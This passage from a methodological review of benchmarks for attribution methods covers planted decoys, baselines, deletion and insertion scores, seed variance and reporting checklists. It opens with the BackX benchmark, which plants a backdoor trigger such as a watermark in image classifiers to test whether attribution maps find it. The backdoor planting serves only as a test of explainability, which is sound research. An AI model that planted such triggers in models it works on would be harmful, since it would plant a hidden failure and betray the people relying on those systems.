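Their benchmark, BackX, plants a backdoor, or trojan, in a model so that a trigger such as a translucent watermark causes a wrong answer. They use an attribution method to explain that answer, then restore the original pixels where the attribution map scores highest, much as Lin and colleagues did. They measure how often the wrong answer remains, how much of the trigger the map covers, and how far the logits return to their original values.

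Yang and colleagues give BackX 3.5 points out of 4 and no earlier benchmark more than 3, but they wrote the criteria and did the scoring themselves. They also acknowledge that partly restored images may differ slightly from the training data. As with the trojan patches, the network may not use every pixel of the trigger.

They compared settings for nine methods on three image collections: CIFAR-10, the traffic signs in GTSRB, and ImageNet. The best settings depended on the kind of method:

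| Methods | Sign | Explained output | Settings for the final comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM and FullGrad | Little effect on GradCAM, mixed for FullGrad | Probabilities did better | Signed, probabilities |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad and guided GradCAM | Absolute values did better | Mixed, but logits located the trigger better | Absolute, logits |
| Integrated gradients and three variants | Absolute values helped, but less on darker images | Logits did better | Signed, logits |

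The difference between logits and probabilities shrank as the number of classes grew. The mixed results for the gradient do not contradict those of Bastings and colleagues, who used only two classes, so no other logits could affect the ranking.

Yang and colleagues then used the settings in the last column to rank the nine methods on the same benchmark. They concluded that gradient methods tend to score higher and that integrated gradients and its variants are more stable across datasets. But they had chosen the settings for the two groups by different rules. They used absolute values for the gradient methods because these scored better, but signed values for integrated gradients to preserve its mathematical properties, even though absolute values had sometimes scored better. They also left out a recalibration step that consistently improved the variants of integrated gradients, because other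 methods had no equivalent. Each decision is defensible, but together they may explain part of the gradient methods' lead.

### What a reference implementation secures

If every paper used the same version of a reference implementation with the same settings, a difference between two papers' scores for a method would have to come from their decoys, networks or scoring, or from chance.

Shared code also makes bugs easier to find, if someone tests it against known answers. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the unit test from software engineering, which checks one small piece of behaviour at a time. Most of its tests use a small hand-set network, as *AttributionLab* did, but each network does only one thing, such as letting one feature cancel another.

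In one test, some features add the same amount to every class's logit and so don't affect the probabilities. The test penalises any attribution to those features, and a perfect score is 0. Lee and colleagues ran Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the features. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the logits and then subtracting the average contribution to all classes. Captum's code subtracted this average when explaining probabilities but not when explaining logits.

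| DeepLIFT on the hand-set network | Average error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, Captum's default | 62.9 |
| Logits, without the correction | 0.99 |
| Logits, with the correction | 0.00 |

Anyone who used the default in a benchmark would have mistaken a bug in the code for a flaw in DeepLIFT. On networks that Lee and colleagues trained for the same task, the default had an error of only 0.002, so the problem could easily have gone unnoticed in a benchmark of trained networks.

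Known answers can also show that a method used too few samples. On a network that computes the logical AND of ten features, KernelSHAP had a mean squared error of 0.355, while Shapley value sampling, another Captum method, had an error of 0.010. Lee and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP does badly on such networks because it fits a linear model, but too few samples seems a likelier cause. The linear model gives the exact Shapley values when it is fitted to every set of features, even for a non-linear network, and ten features have only 1,024 sets. A designer could check by raising the number of samples until the scores stop changing.

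Correct code can fail a unit test if the test defines importance differently from the method. Lee and colleagues derive most of their expected attributions by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, which is one definition of importance among several. To test the code alone, the expected answer should come from the method's own formula. In the earlier example of x₁x₂, integrated gradients and occlusion give different scores, and each is correct by its own formula.

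Existing toolkits fix different parts of the procedure. Lee and colleagues describe Quantus as a collection of over 30 evaluation metrics that users apply to their own data, and OpenXAI as a full pipeline with datasets, trained models and attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus as a reference implementation for metrics. Researchers who use Quantus still have to report how they computed the attributions, because the same metric code will score an averaged gradient and an L2 gradient as two different methods.

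### What shared code can't settle

A reference implementation also locks in one person's settings. If Bastings and colleagues had published code that averaged the slopes, and everyone had adopted it, the gradient would have kept scoring poorly on BERT, and the agreement between studies would have looked like strong evidence against the method. Code that used L2 would have favoured the gradient on BERT and penalised it on the LSTM's toxicity task.

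A consistent bias is better than an unknown one if the code is public and the settings are on record, because readers can identify it. But they can correct for a setting only if someone has measured its effect, and a fixed setting gives nobody a reason to measure it. A reference implementation therefore works best as a shared starting point that every study runs, with results from other settings reported next to it.

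The simplest way to fix a method's implementation is to declare a grid of settings before running the benchmark and publish the result for every combination. For integrated gradients on images, the grid might cover four baselines (black, white, grey and blurred), signed or absolute scores, and logits or probabilities, which makes 16 combinations. Readers can then see whether a method beats its rivals in all 16 or only under certain settings, and which settings those are.

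A designer who wants a single score per method has to tune the settings, and should give each method the same number of attempts. Bastings and colleagues describe nine LIME settings for BERT but only two for input times gradient. If every score were a random number between 0 and 1, the best of nine attempts would average 0.90 and the best of two 0.67, so the method with more settings would usually win by luck. Equal attempts may still require very different amounts of computation, which the designer should also report. A gradient needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while LIME may need 3,000 forward passes.

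The tuning should use different decoys from the final test. But if all the tuning decoys are alike, tuning can make a method's results worse. In the example with the black and white patches, a designer who tuned integrated gradients on a black patch would choose a white baseline, which gives a white patch no attribution. The tuning decoys should therefore vary in the same ways as the test decoys, without including any of them. They should also vary in difficulty, because on the LSTM, input times gradient found the single word in IMDB every time but had a precision of only 0.35 on the context shortcut.

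Someone auditing a real network usually has no decoys to tune on, so a method's score with default settings may be more useful to them than its tuned score. A benchmark can report both, since the tuned score shows what the method could do when an expert tunes it.

A method's inventors can often spot a bad setting faster than anyone else. DeepLIFT's inventors, for instance, would probably have noticed that the code applied their correction to the wrong output. But inventors also have an interest in the result, so the designer should ask for their advice before they see the test decoys, and then publish it.

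### What to disclose

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution methods. Here is how someone who runs integrated gradients on Decoy-MNIST might fill it in:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and explained output | Network trained on Decoy-MNIST, logit of the predicted digit, one map per test image |
| 2. Features and display | Single pixels, absolute values, no smoothing or rescaling |
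| 3. Baseline input | Uniform mid-grey image |
| 4. Meaning of a missing feature | The pixel takes its baseline value |
| 5. Path or sampling | Straight line, 50 steps, Gauss–Legendre rule |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Signed scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), absolute scores do not |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Largest error in that sum over the test images, no random sampling |
| 8. Sanity check | Rank correlation with maps from networks with random weights |
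| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Fall in the logit after deleting the top pixels, change in the map after adding slight noise |
| 10. Known weaknesses | A swatch close to mid-grey gets almost no attribution |

The last entry would be a warning that a low score on images with the swatch for a 5 is weak evidence about whether the network uses the swatch.

Sarpong and Commey also describe what to check before claiming that two methods disagree. Researchers should first confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, and then compare their baselines and definitions of a missing feature. They should then rerun each method with more steps or samples to see how much of the gap is approximation error. They should report a real disagreement only if a gap remains. By this standard, the L1 gradient and input times gradient don't disagree about tokens A and B, because they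 measure different things.

A decoy benchmark also needs to report two details that are not among the ten items: the library's version and how the researchers chose their settings. A later release may correct an error like the one in DeepLIFT and change the score, and a reader who sees only the final settings can't tell whether the researchers chose them in advance or after trying 30 others.

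## Choosing the score

Two reasonable scores can rank the same attribution maps in opposite orders. So even after fixing the decoy, the network and the methods, a designer can still decide which method wins by choosing the score.

### Scores that use the mask

Benchmarks with a mask marking the decoy mostly use the same scores as the earlier examples with bird photographs and planted words: the share of the attribution inside the mask (usually ignoring signs), the precision among the k highest-ranked pixels (where k is often the number of pixels in the mask), and how far down the ranking one must go to find the whole decoy.

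Suppose a decoy covers 4 pixels of a 100-pixel image. Method X puts 0.5 of its attribution on one decoy pixel and none on the other three. It spreads the remaining 0.5 evenly over the 96 pixels outside the decoy, giving them 0.0052 each. Method Y puts 0.08 on each decoy pixel and spreads the remaining 0.68 evenly over the pixels outside, giving them 0.0071 each.

| Score | Method X | Method Y | Random map, on average |
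|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside the mask | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Precision at 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Rank at which all four pixels are found | 100 | 4 | 81 |
| AUC | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top pixel lies in the mask | Yes | Yes | 4% of the time |

AUC here is the chance that a random decoy pixel ranks above a random pixel outside the decoy. The last row is a test called the pointing game.

X scores higher on share, Y scores higher on precision, rank and AUC, and they tie on the pointing game. Which map describes the network better depends on which decoy pixels the network relies on. Y has the right order if the network relies on all four equally, but X is closer to the truth if it relies only on the pixel that X highlights.

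Each score can also change when the other does not. Moving 0.01 from X's bright pixel to each of its three empty ones would raise its precision from 0.25 to 1.00 and leave its share at 0.50. Squaring every attribution, as some versions of the gradient do, leaves both rankings unchanged but raises Y's share from 0.32 to 0.84.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) proposed the share and the precision as scores for images. They tested ten attribution methods on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what material a tiny cyan sphere is made of. For simple questions like this one, the mask covers the object the question asks about. The share does not require a map to fill the whole object, and the network may need only part of it. They argue that the same is true of precision, but when k equals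 the size of the mask, precision reaches 1 only if the top k pixels fill the mask exactly, which is why X does badly on it.

Arras and colleagues also combined the colour channels in ten ways and reported the best result for each method and each score. A method's share and its precision may therefore come from different maps, and a user would have to choose one.

A random map's share grows with the decoy's size, so scores for decoys of different sizes are not directly comparable. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package that plants signals in time series, can adjust its AUC scores for the proportion of the series that the mask covers. A designer who uses the share can report the random map's score next to each result.

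### Scores that need no mask

Without a mask, researchers usually turn to deletion and insertion tests. The deletion score adds up the outputs after each replacement, starting with the highest-ranked feature:

Deletion = f(x with the top 1 replaced) + f(x with the top 2 replaced) + … + f(x with all d replaced)

A lower total is better because it means the output falls early. Insertion restores the original values in the same order, so a higher total is better. People often plot the outputs as a curve and report the area under it.

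These scores can rank methods differently from a comparison with the known answer. On Zhang and colleagues' hand-set network, integrated gradients ranked first of eight methods on both insertion and deletion, but seventh when they compared the maps with the mask. The two scores also disagreed with each other about DeepSHAP, which ranked second on deletion and last on insertion.

The value that replaces a deleted feature can change which method wins. Suppose that a model computes f = x₁ + 2x₂ and the input is (0.9, 0.2), so the output is 1.3. The gradient is (1, 2) and ranks x₂ first. Input times gradient is (0.9, 0.4) and ranks x₁ first. Here are their deletion scores with two kinds of replacement:

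| Replacement | x₁ first (input times gradient) | x₂ first (gradient) | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to 0 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | Input times gradient |
| Lower the feature by 0.2 | 1.1 + 0.7 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 | Gradient |

Setting a feature to zero removes its weight times its value, which is what input times gradient measures. Lowering each feature by the same amount instead removes a quantity proportional to its weight alone, which is what the gradient measures.

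In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove the first result for all linear models. When the replacement is zero, input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the output over many random masks, all get the best possible deletion score. They also claim that the gradient and SmoothGrad are the best methods when random noise between 0 and 1 is added instead, but that proof seems to contain a sign error. The noise averages ½, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. The lowest total therefore comes from changing the features with the lowest weights first, whereas the gradient puts them last. Their broader point still holds, as the table shows.

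### How much the replacement matters for image networks

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They calculated deletion scores with 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including zero, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of methods changed so much that they warn that a researcher could choose a replacement to make a particular method look good.

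Insertion gave steadier rankings on this network, although less so on a vision transformer. But about 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data, judging by how far the network's internal representation of them was from that of any training image. Insertion starts with an image of only replacement values, so a method can score well by quickly making the image resemble the training data again. Deletion, by contrast, got most of its score from images closer to the training data. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a stable ranking, but the ranking still varied when Picard and colleagues tried this with ten replacements.

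They argue that a good replacement should remove information without producing an image unlike those the network was trained on. The usual replacements did better on one of these aims only by doing worse on the other, and the network assigned a class with high confidence to some images that contained nothing but the replacement. Filling the gaps with an image generator can put the removed information back. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them and that snow is deleted, the generator fills the gap with more snow.

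Their remedy is to compute a separate replacement image for each network. The image keeps the dataset's average strength at each spatial frequency, and they adjust its other properties until the features entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The output then depends almost entirely on that layer's constant terms. This gave a better trade-off than the existing replacements, but they acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. The better trade-off also doesn't show that the replacement ranks attribution methods correctly, which would have to be tested on a network with a known answer, such as one with a planted decoy.

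### Replacing words in language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared replacements on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The four English tasks were judging the sentiment of short (SST-2) and long (IMDB) film reviews, sorting news stories by topic (AG News), and deciding how two sentences are logically related (e-SNLI). *ICE* also covers sentiment tests in six other languages.

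They kept the 20% of tokens that attention or the gradient ranked highest and measured how much of the model's confidence in its answer remained:

retention = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

Here s is the model's score for its answer. In their example, the score is 0.78 for the full review, 0.50 for an empty one and 0.72 for the kept words alone, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They then repeated the test with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of these random sets that the attribution method beats, and an uninformative method would average about 50%.

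They dealt with the remaining 80% of the text in two ways, either deleting it or replacing it with passages from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label. Some of the resulting win rates differ greatly:

| Model, task and method | Rest deleted | Rest replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
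| Llama 3.2, IMDB, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

On e-SNLI with Llama 3.2, attention narrowly beat the gradient when the rest of the text was deleted but lost by 41 points when it was replaced. Attention's own win rate was 44 points higher with deletion than with replacement, but a gap that large was exceptional. Across the 21 combinations of a model and a short-text task, deletion gave attention a higher win rate in 67% of cases, and the median difference was only 1.7 points. On IMDB, replacement gave attention the higher win rate for four of the seven models, by up to 23 points.

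Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages the input badly, while replacement preserves its length. Replacement also requires the kept tokens to outweigh other text that may point to a different answer, whereas after deletion they only have to be enough on their own.

The number of tokens kept can also reverse a ranking. For GPT-2 on German reviews, the gradient had a higher win rate than attention when 10% of the tokens were kept (54.5% against 47.2%), but a lower one when 20% were kept (46.2% against 52.7%).

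The random sets reveal failures that a raw retention score would hide. In 18 of the 56 English results with deletion, the win rate was below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call anti-faithful. That label may be too strong for some of the 18. Half are within 5.5 points of 50%, and the paper's confidence intervals for other results extend up to 5.5 points in each direction. Some results also vary for reasons other than the replacement. Attention's win rate for GPT-2 on French is 15.8% in the main test and 49.0% in the test of different token counts, though both figures come from keeping 20% and deleting the rest.

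They recommend reporting both replacements and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. Agreement is some evidence, but the two replacements may share a bias, and these texts contain no planted signal that could reveal it.

### Methods that perform the test's own operation

A method has an advantage if it performs the same operation as the test. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compares a new attribution method of the same name with existing ones on ImageNet photographs divided into 16 patches. The right answer for each patch is the change in the network's output when that patch alone is deleted. The score is the rank correlation between these answers and a method's attributions, averaged over three networks.

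KernelSHAP had the highest correlation. Because it works by deleting patches in the same way as the test, the paper lists it separately as a "benchmark-aligned reference". A second test uses FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures made up of known parts. There, the test replaces parts with a background texture or a computed fill, neither of which the methods had used:

| Method | ImageNet, same deletion | FunnyBirds, different replacements |
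|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.447 | 0.299 |
| DECAF, nine steps | 0.379 | 0.406 |
| Effect of a single removal, ignoring its sign | 0.371 | 0.324 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.341 | 0.197 |

The two columns also use different images, so the change of operation may not explain the whole reversal. Better evidence of the operation's effect comes from within FunnyBirds, where the effect of a single removal had an average correlation of 0.913 when the test removed parts in the same way and 0.324 when it used the other replacements.

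Listing KernelSHAP separately is fair, but on ImageNet DECAF also benefits from matching the way the right answer is defined. DECAF gradually reveals the photograph with and without a patch and compares the outputs at each step. The last step is the same deletion that defines the right answer, so DECAF should also be listed separately in this test if aligned methods are.

KernelSHAP may lead partly because it keeps the sign, while DECAF's scores are never negative. On ImageNet, the single-removal score uses the same measurements as the right answer but has a correlation of only 0.371 with it, apparently because it drops the sign, which the right answer includes. If so, ordinary occlusion with the same deletion would have a correlation of 1.

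*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on deletion and insertion, which is the most extreme form of alignment. A good deletion score then shows mainly that the training worked. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a similar case in text. Value Zeroing, which sets features to zero and measures the effect, should in theory get the best possible score on deletion and insertion tests that track the predicted probability. Counting how often the predicted class changes may reduce that advantage.

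A method's alignment with the test is not a problem if the test matches the user's question. Someone who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails and returns zero should set its reading to zero, and a method that does the same should score highest. But that score is little evidence of how well the method finds a watermark.

### Fixing the score before seeing the results

A designer who computes six scores and then chooses one can usually find a score that suits a favoured method. The following order of work prevents this:

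1. Write down what the user will do with the attribution.
2. Choose the main score to match that use, and fix its details, such as k, the treatment of signs and the replacement value.
3. Choose at least one other score that could reverse the ranking.
4. Publish these choices, then run the methods and report every score, along with the scores of a random map.

For some common uses, the choices might be:

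| What the user will do | Main score | Score that could reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the few brightest pixels for an artefact | Precision at a small k | Share inside the mask |
| Find every pixel of an artefact in order to remove it | Rank at which all of the decoy is found | Precision at a small k |
| Compare how much attribution a region gets in two networks | Share inside the mask | Precision at the size of the mask |
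| Predict what happens when inputs go missing | Deletion, with the value that missing inputs would really take | Deletion, with a replacement that none of the methods uses |

The second score is useful only if it can rank maps differently from the first. The relative importance score from the watermark experiment, for example, is the share adjusted for the size of the mask, so the two always rank maps in the same order when the mask size is fixed. A designer can check for this by computing both scores on invented maps like X and Y before running any real method.

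Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend using several kinds of score and reporting where they disagree. When the main score and the second one rank two methods differently, the designer should limit the claim to the use chosen in step 1. In the 100-pixel example, Y would be the better choice for someone who inspects only the top four pixels, and the designer would also report that X put more of its attribution on the decoy.

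## Repeating over seeds, and what seeds leave unmeasured

Even a score that the designer chose in advance can come from a lucky run, as happened in the first run of Zhou and colleagues' harder beer-review test. Repeating an experiment with new seeds shows how much of a score is due to luck, but not how much is due to the decoy's design, because the design stays the same across seeds.

### What each seed controls

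A decoy benchmark contains several random processes. Changing one while holding the others fixed answers a different question each time:

| Random process | What changes | What the spread of scores shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data generation | The training and test examples | Whether the result depends on one sample of data |
| Decoy placement | The corner it lands in, or the images that carry it | Whether the result depends on chance positions |
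| Training | The initial weights, the order of the examples, and any random switching-off of units (dropout) | Whether the result holds for other networks trained in the same way |
| Sampling inside the attribution method | The perturbed copies or the values that stand in for missing features | Whether the method gives the same answer twice for one network |

Training with new data or new initial weights produces a different network, which may rely more or less on the decoy. If it does, a good attribution map should change too, so a difference between two networks' maps isn't necessarily an error. Drawing new samples inside the attribution method doesn't change the network, so any spread this causes is noise in the method.

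Some benchmarks change the dataset, network and attribution run together with each new seed. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) does this for all four of its seeds, so nobody can trace the reported spread to any one of the three.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured each source of randomness separately in ordinary accuracy benchmarks. On five tasks, they reran training 200 times per source while holding the others fixed. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, so a study that varies only the initial weights misses the largest source.

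Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, did something similar for attributions. They trained 100 networks for each source of randomness and compared the top-ranked features of networks that had made the same prediction. Changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap on tabular data, but the sources differed less on images. Accuracy varied little even when the top-ranked features differed, and its standard deviation on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 0.5 percentage points.

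The separate effects don't simply add up to the total. In one setting of a spoken-letter task, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.7 points when only the initial weights changed, 1.1 for the order of the examples and 0.8 for dropout. Independent effects of those sizes would combine to 2.2, but changing all three at once gave 1.6. When Apicella and colleagues varied one process, they held the others at a single seed, and another choice of seed might have given a different spread. A designer who wants the total should also do runs in which everything varies.

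Changing the seed sometimes has no effect on the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 models with different seeds using XGBoost, a library for decision trees. With the random sampling of rows and columns switched off, all 50 were identical. But when they kept the seed fixed and trained on different 80% samples of the data, 45 pairs of features had an unstable order.

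### Rerunning only the attribution method

The way to repeat an experiment with the least compute is to keep the trained network and rerun the attribution method. For the gradient and integrated gradients, which involve no sampling, this normally returns the same map. For a sampling method, it measures only the sampling noise. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 between networks and 1 between reruns on the same network, the reruns will have a standard deviation of 1, while the total is √(9 + 1), or about 3.2.

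Caraker and colleagues measured both kinds of spread on a breast-tumour dataset with 30 features, or 435 pairs of features. They called a pair unstable if the two features swapped order more than 10% of the time. When they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, each time using a new random sample of 50 rows to stand in for missing features, 11% of the pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 separately trained networks.

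Some of that 87% may come from changes in the data, because their seeds normally also redraw the split between training and test examples. With XGBoost, 37% of pairs were unstable when every seed had its own split, and 23% when all the models shared one. They attribute the difference to the test examples, but the training examples changed as well.

Sampling noise can cause more disagreement than retraining the model. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the training seed and the SHAP seed separately on four tables. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small tables, which had 392 and 988 rows. Resampling the stand-in rows caused more on the two large ones, which had about 45,000 rows each. On one of the large tables, which contains credit records, two runs of KernelSHAP with 100 stand-in rows gave different top features 42.9% of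 the time. More training data may reduce the variation between models without making 100 stand-in rows any more representative. Rerunning only SHAP would still leave the remaining variation between models unmeasured.

Attributions can be repeatable and still be poor. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random stand-in rows with a summary of clusters in the data, the attributions varied much less from run to run. On the credit table, however, they were roughly three to eight times as far from the attributions computed with the full dataset.

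When the interpretability tool is itself a trained network, its training seed matters too. Sparse autoencoders, for example, learn to break a model's internal activity into separate features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares autoencoders trained with different seeds. The share of features with a match in the other autoencoder fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. An autoencoder trained with one seed might therefore find a planted feature that one trained with another seed misses.

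### When the decoy duplicates a natural feature

Seeds can disagree even if the attribution method makes no mistakes. Take a decoy p and a natural feature n that are always equal in the training data, both +1 or both −1, and a network that computes

f = wp + (1 − w)n

Because p equals n, the output and accuracy are the same for every value of w. Training therefore doesn't favor any value, and w might end up at 0.8 with one seed and 0.3 with another. The gradient is then (0.8, 0.2) for the first network and (0.3, 0.7) for the second. Each gradient describes its network correctly, but a benchmark that requires the decoy to rank first will pass the gradient on one network and fail it on the other.

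Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can avoid this conflict. They consider three properties:

- A **faithful** ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger.
- A **stable** ranking is the same for every model.
- A **complete** ranking decides every pair, so it has no ties.

The proof assumes that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model gives j the larger attribution and another gives it to k. This is called the Rashomon property, after a film whose witnesses contradict one another. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must rank one feature above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it ranks them in that order for both models. But the second model gives k the larger attribution, so a faithful ranking must put k above j for that model, which is a contradiction.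 If the ranking puts k above j instead, it is unfaithful to the first model.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the data and training. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold if the two features are interchangeable in the data and training is random but treats them alike. Each feature would then come first in half of the models. They acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal.

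Correlation alone is not enough to cause instability, although the paper's subtitle mentions only "collinearity" (strong correlation). In the tumour data, two measurements of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped only 2% of the time because the two features differed clearly in importance. A dataset of real loans had three correlated pairs but no instability. The colour images of Ross and colleagues may be another exception, since the network learned the corner rule after every restart.

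The theorem says roughly that a single ranking can't describe models that differ, and no more than that. But the ground truth in a decoy benchmark is often such a ranking, because it puts the decoy above everything else in every network. If the networks differ in how much they rely on each feature, that ground truth is wrong for some of them, and adding seeds would only average valid results with invalid ones.

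The designer can prevent the problem by breaking the link between the natural feature and the label, as Zhou and colleagues did with random labels, or can instead measure each network's reliance on each feature separately. In the example, flipping p alone changes the first network's output by 1.6, while flipping n alone changes it by 0.4. In the second network, the changes are 0.6 and 1.4. A method should therefore rank the decoy above the natural feature in the first network and below it in the second.

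Caraker and colleagues instead propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 models and accepting ties. This suits someone who wants to know which features a training procedure tends to use, but it doesn't test whether a method describes any one network. It may also take more models than they suggest. For the most unstable pair in the tumour data, averages over 25 models still disagreed 29.8% of the time. Averages over 50 models never disagreed, but with only 50 models in total, only one such average was possible.

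### How much recent scores vary

Changing the seed can barely affect the score on one task and change it substantially on another. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests an attribution method for language models on MIB, a benchmark for locating the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. The method itself needs training, and the paper compares three seeds on 12 combinations of task and model. For GPT-2 on one task, the main score averaged 1.70 with a standard deviation of 0.009. For a Llama model on difficult science questions, the seed used for the paper's headline results scored 2.99 and the average was 2.50, so the other two seeds must have averaged about 2.25. There is no sign that this seed was picked for its high scores, since it scored below average elsewhere and the overall average hardly changed (2.06 against 2.03). But a single run with it would have given a misleading impression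 of how the method performs on the science questions.

Fine-grained rankings tend to be less reproducible than coarse ones. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies gradient attribution to networks that plan vehicle routes, with four training seeds for each type of network. The most important location matched between two seeds only about half the time. The most important family of features matched in 95–99% of comparisons for one type of network, but in as few as about 63% for others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) scores shortcuts by comparing how networks rank the regions of an image. Two of its three scores were highly stable across training seeds, and the third was somewhat less stable. A benchmark that tests whether the decoy's region stands out may therefore need fewer seeds than one that scores the order of individual pixels.

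The choice of test examples can matter as much as the training. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the gap between two groups' influence scores ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations depending on which 2,000 prompts the researchers drew, so even its direction changed. The signs of the underlying feature weights were steadier, agreeing 77–80% of the time.

### One design with 25 seeds, or five designs with five

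All of these runs repeat a fixed design. Suppose now that a method's score has a standard deviation of 6 points between decoy designs, such as patches of different colours and sizes, and 4 points between seeds within a design. With D designs and S seeds for each, the standard error of the average score, meaning its typical distance from the true average over all such designs, is

SE = √( 6²/D + 4²/(D × S) )

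For one design with 25 seeds, a researcher who considers only the seeds gets 4/√25, or 0.8. That is the right figure for a claim about this particular decoy. For a claim about how well the method finds decoys in general, the formula gives √(36 + 0.64), or 6.05. The same 25 runs are worth much more when they cover several designs:

| Designs | Seeds per design | Total runs | Standard error for designs in general |
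|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 6.05 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 2.80 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 1.44 |

With a single design, the error can never fall below 6, because more seeds reduce only the second term. Using 25 designs with one seed each gives the smallest error, but then nobody can separate the spread due to designs from the spread due to seeds. Five designs with five seeds each allow a rough estimate of both, but a 95% interval based on five designs has to extend 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, which here is 7.8 points.

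The formula assumes the designs are drawn at random from all the designs the claim covers. Five nearly identical patches would make the error look small while testing little of that range.

Bouthillier and colleagues describe the same effect as a correlation between runs. If k runs share a fixed choice, so that their scores have a variance V and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

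V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

In the example, V is 36 + 16 = 52, and two runs of the same design have a correlation of 36/52, or 0.69. With k = 25, the formula gives 36.64, whose square root is again 6.05.

In their own experiments, the fixed choice was the result of tuning the network's training settings. When they changed only the initial weights, 100 runs were equivalent to at most about two fully independent ones. When they varied everything except the tuning, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. This second approach took 21 hours of computing, compared with the 1,070 needed to repeat the tuning for every run.

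### Reporting the runs

A benchmark report should state how many seeds it used and what each one controlled. "Five seeds" could mean five datasets, five networks or five runs of LIME on a single network. The report should also list every score, because an average and a standard deviation can hide a single run that succeeded almost completely, as in the beer reviews.

Comparisons between methods should use paired differences, with both methods explaining the same networks and images. In this invented example, the scores move up and down together because some networks are easier to explain:

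| Seed | Method A | Method B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 59 | 3 |
| 2 | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| 3 | 66 | 62 | 4 |
| 4 | 74 | 71 | 3 |
| 5 | 68 | 65 | 3 |
| Average | 68 | 65 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.7 |

Treating the two columns as unrelated gives a 95% interval for the difference of −3.7 to 9.7, so either method could be better. The paired differences give an interval of 2.1 to 3.9. Pairing removes the variation that both methods share, but it doesn't remove any advantage the design gives one of them, so method A might still lose on a patch of another colour.

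Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend reporting how often A beats B. They would call A better if the interval for this proportion has its lower end above 50% and its upper end at 75% or higher. In their simulations, which used 50 runs, this rule missed about 30% of the real improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. With only a few seeds, a count of wins is weak evidence. A beat B in all five rows above, but if the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all five in 1 out of 16 such experiments.

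A confidence interval has to cover the relevant source of variation. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which tests a tool for describing features inside language models, reports scores for all four seeds and a paired difference of 24.5 points from an existing set of descriptions, with a 95% interval of 20.2 to 28.8. But the interval comes from resampling the features to be described, so it doesn't include variation between training seeds.

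A few pilot runs can show how many seeds to use. Caraker and colleagues have a formula for the number of models needed to rank two features, and it works for ranking two methods as well. If s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and Δ is the true gap, the better method will have the higher average about 95% of the time when the number of seeds is at least

2.71 × s²/Δ²

With a standard deviation of 4 points, a gap of 2 points requires 11 seeds and a gap of 1 point requires 44.

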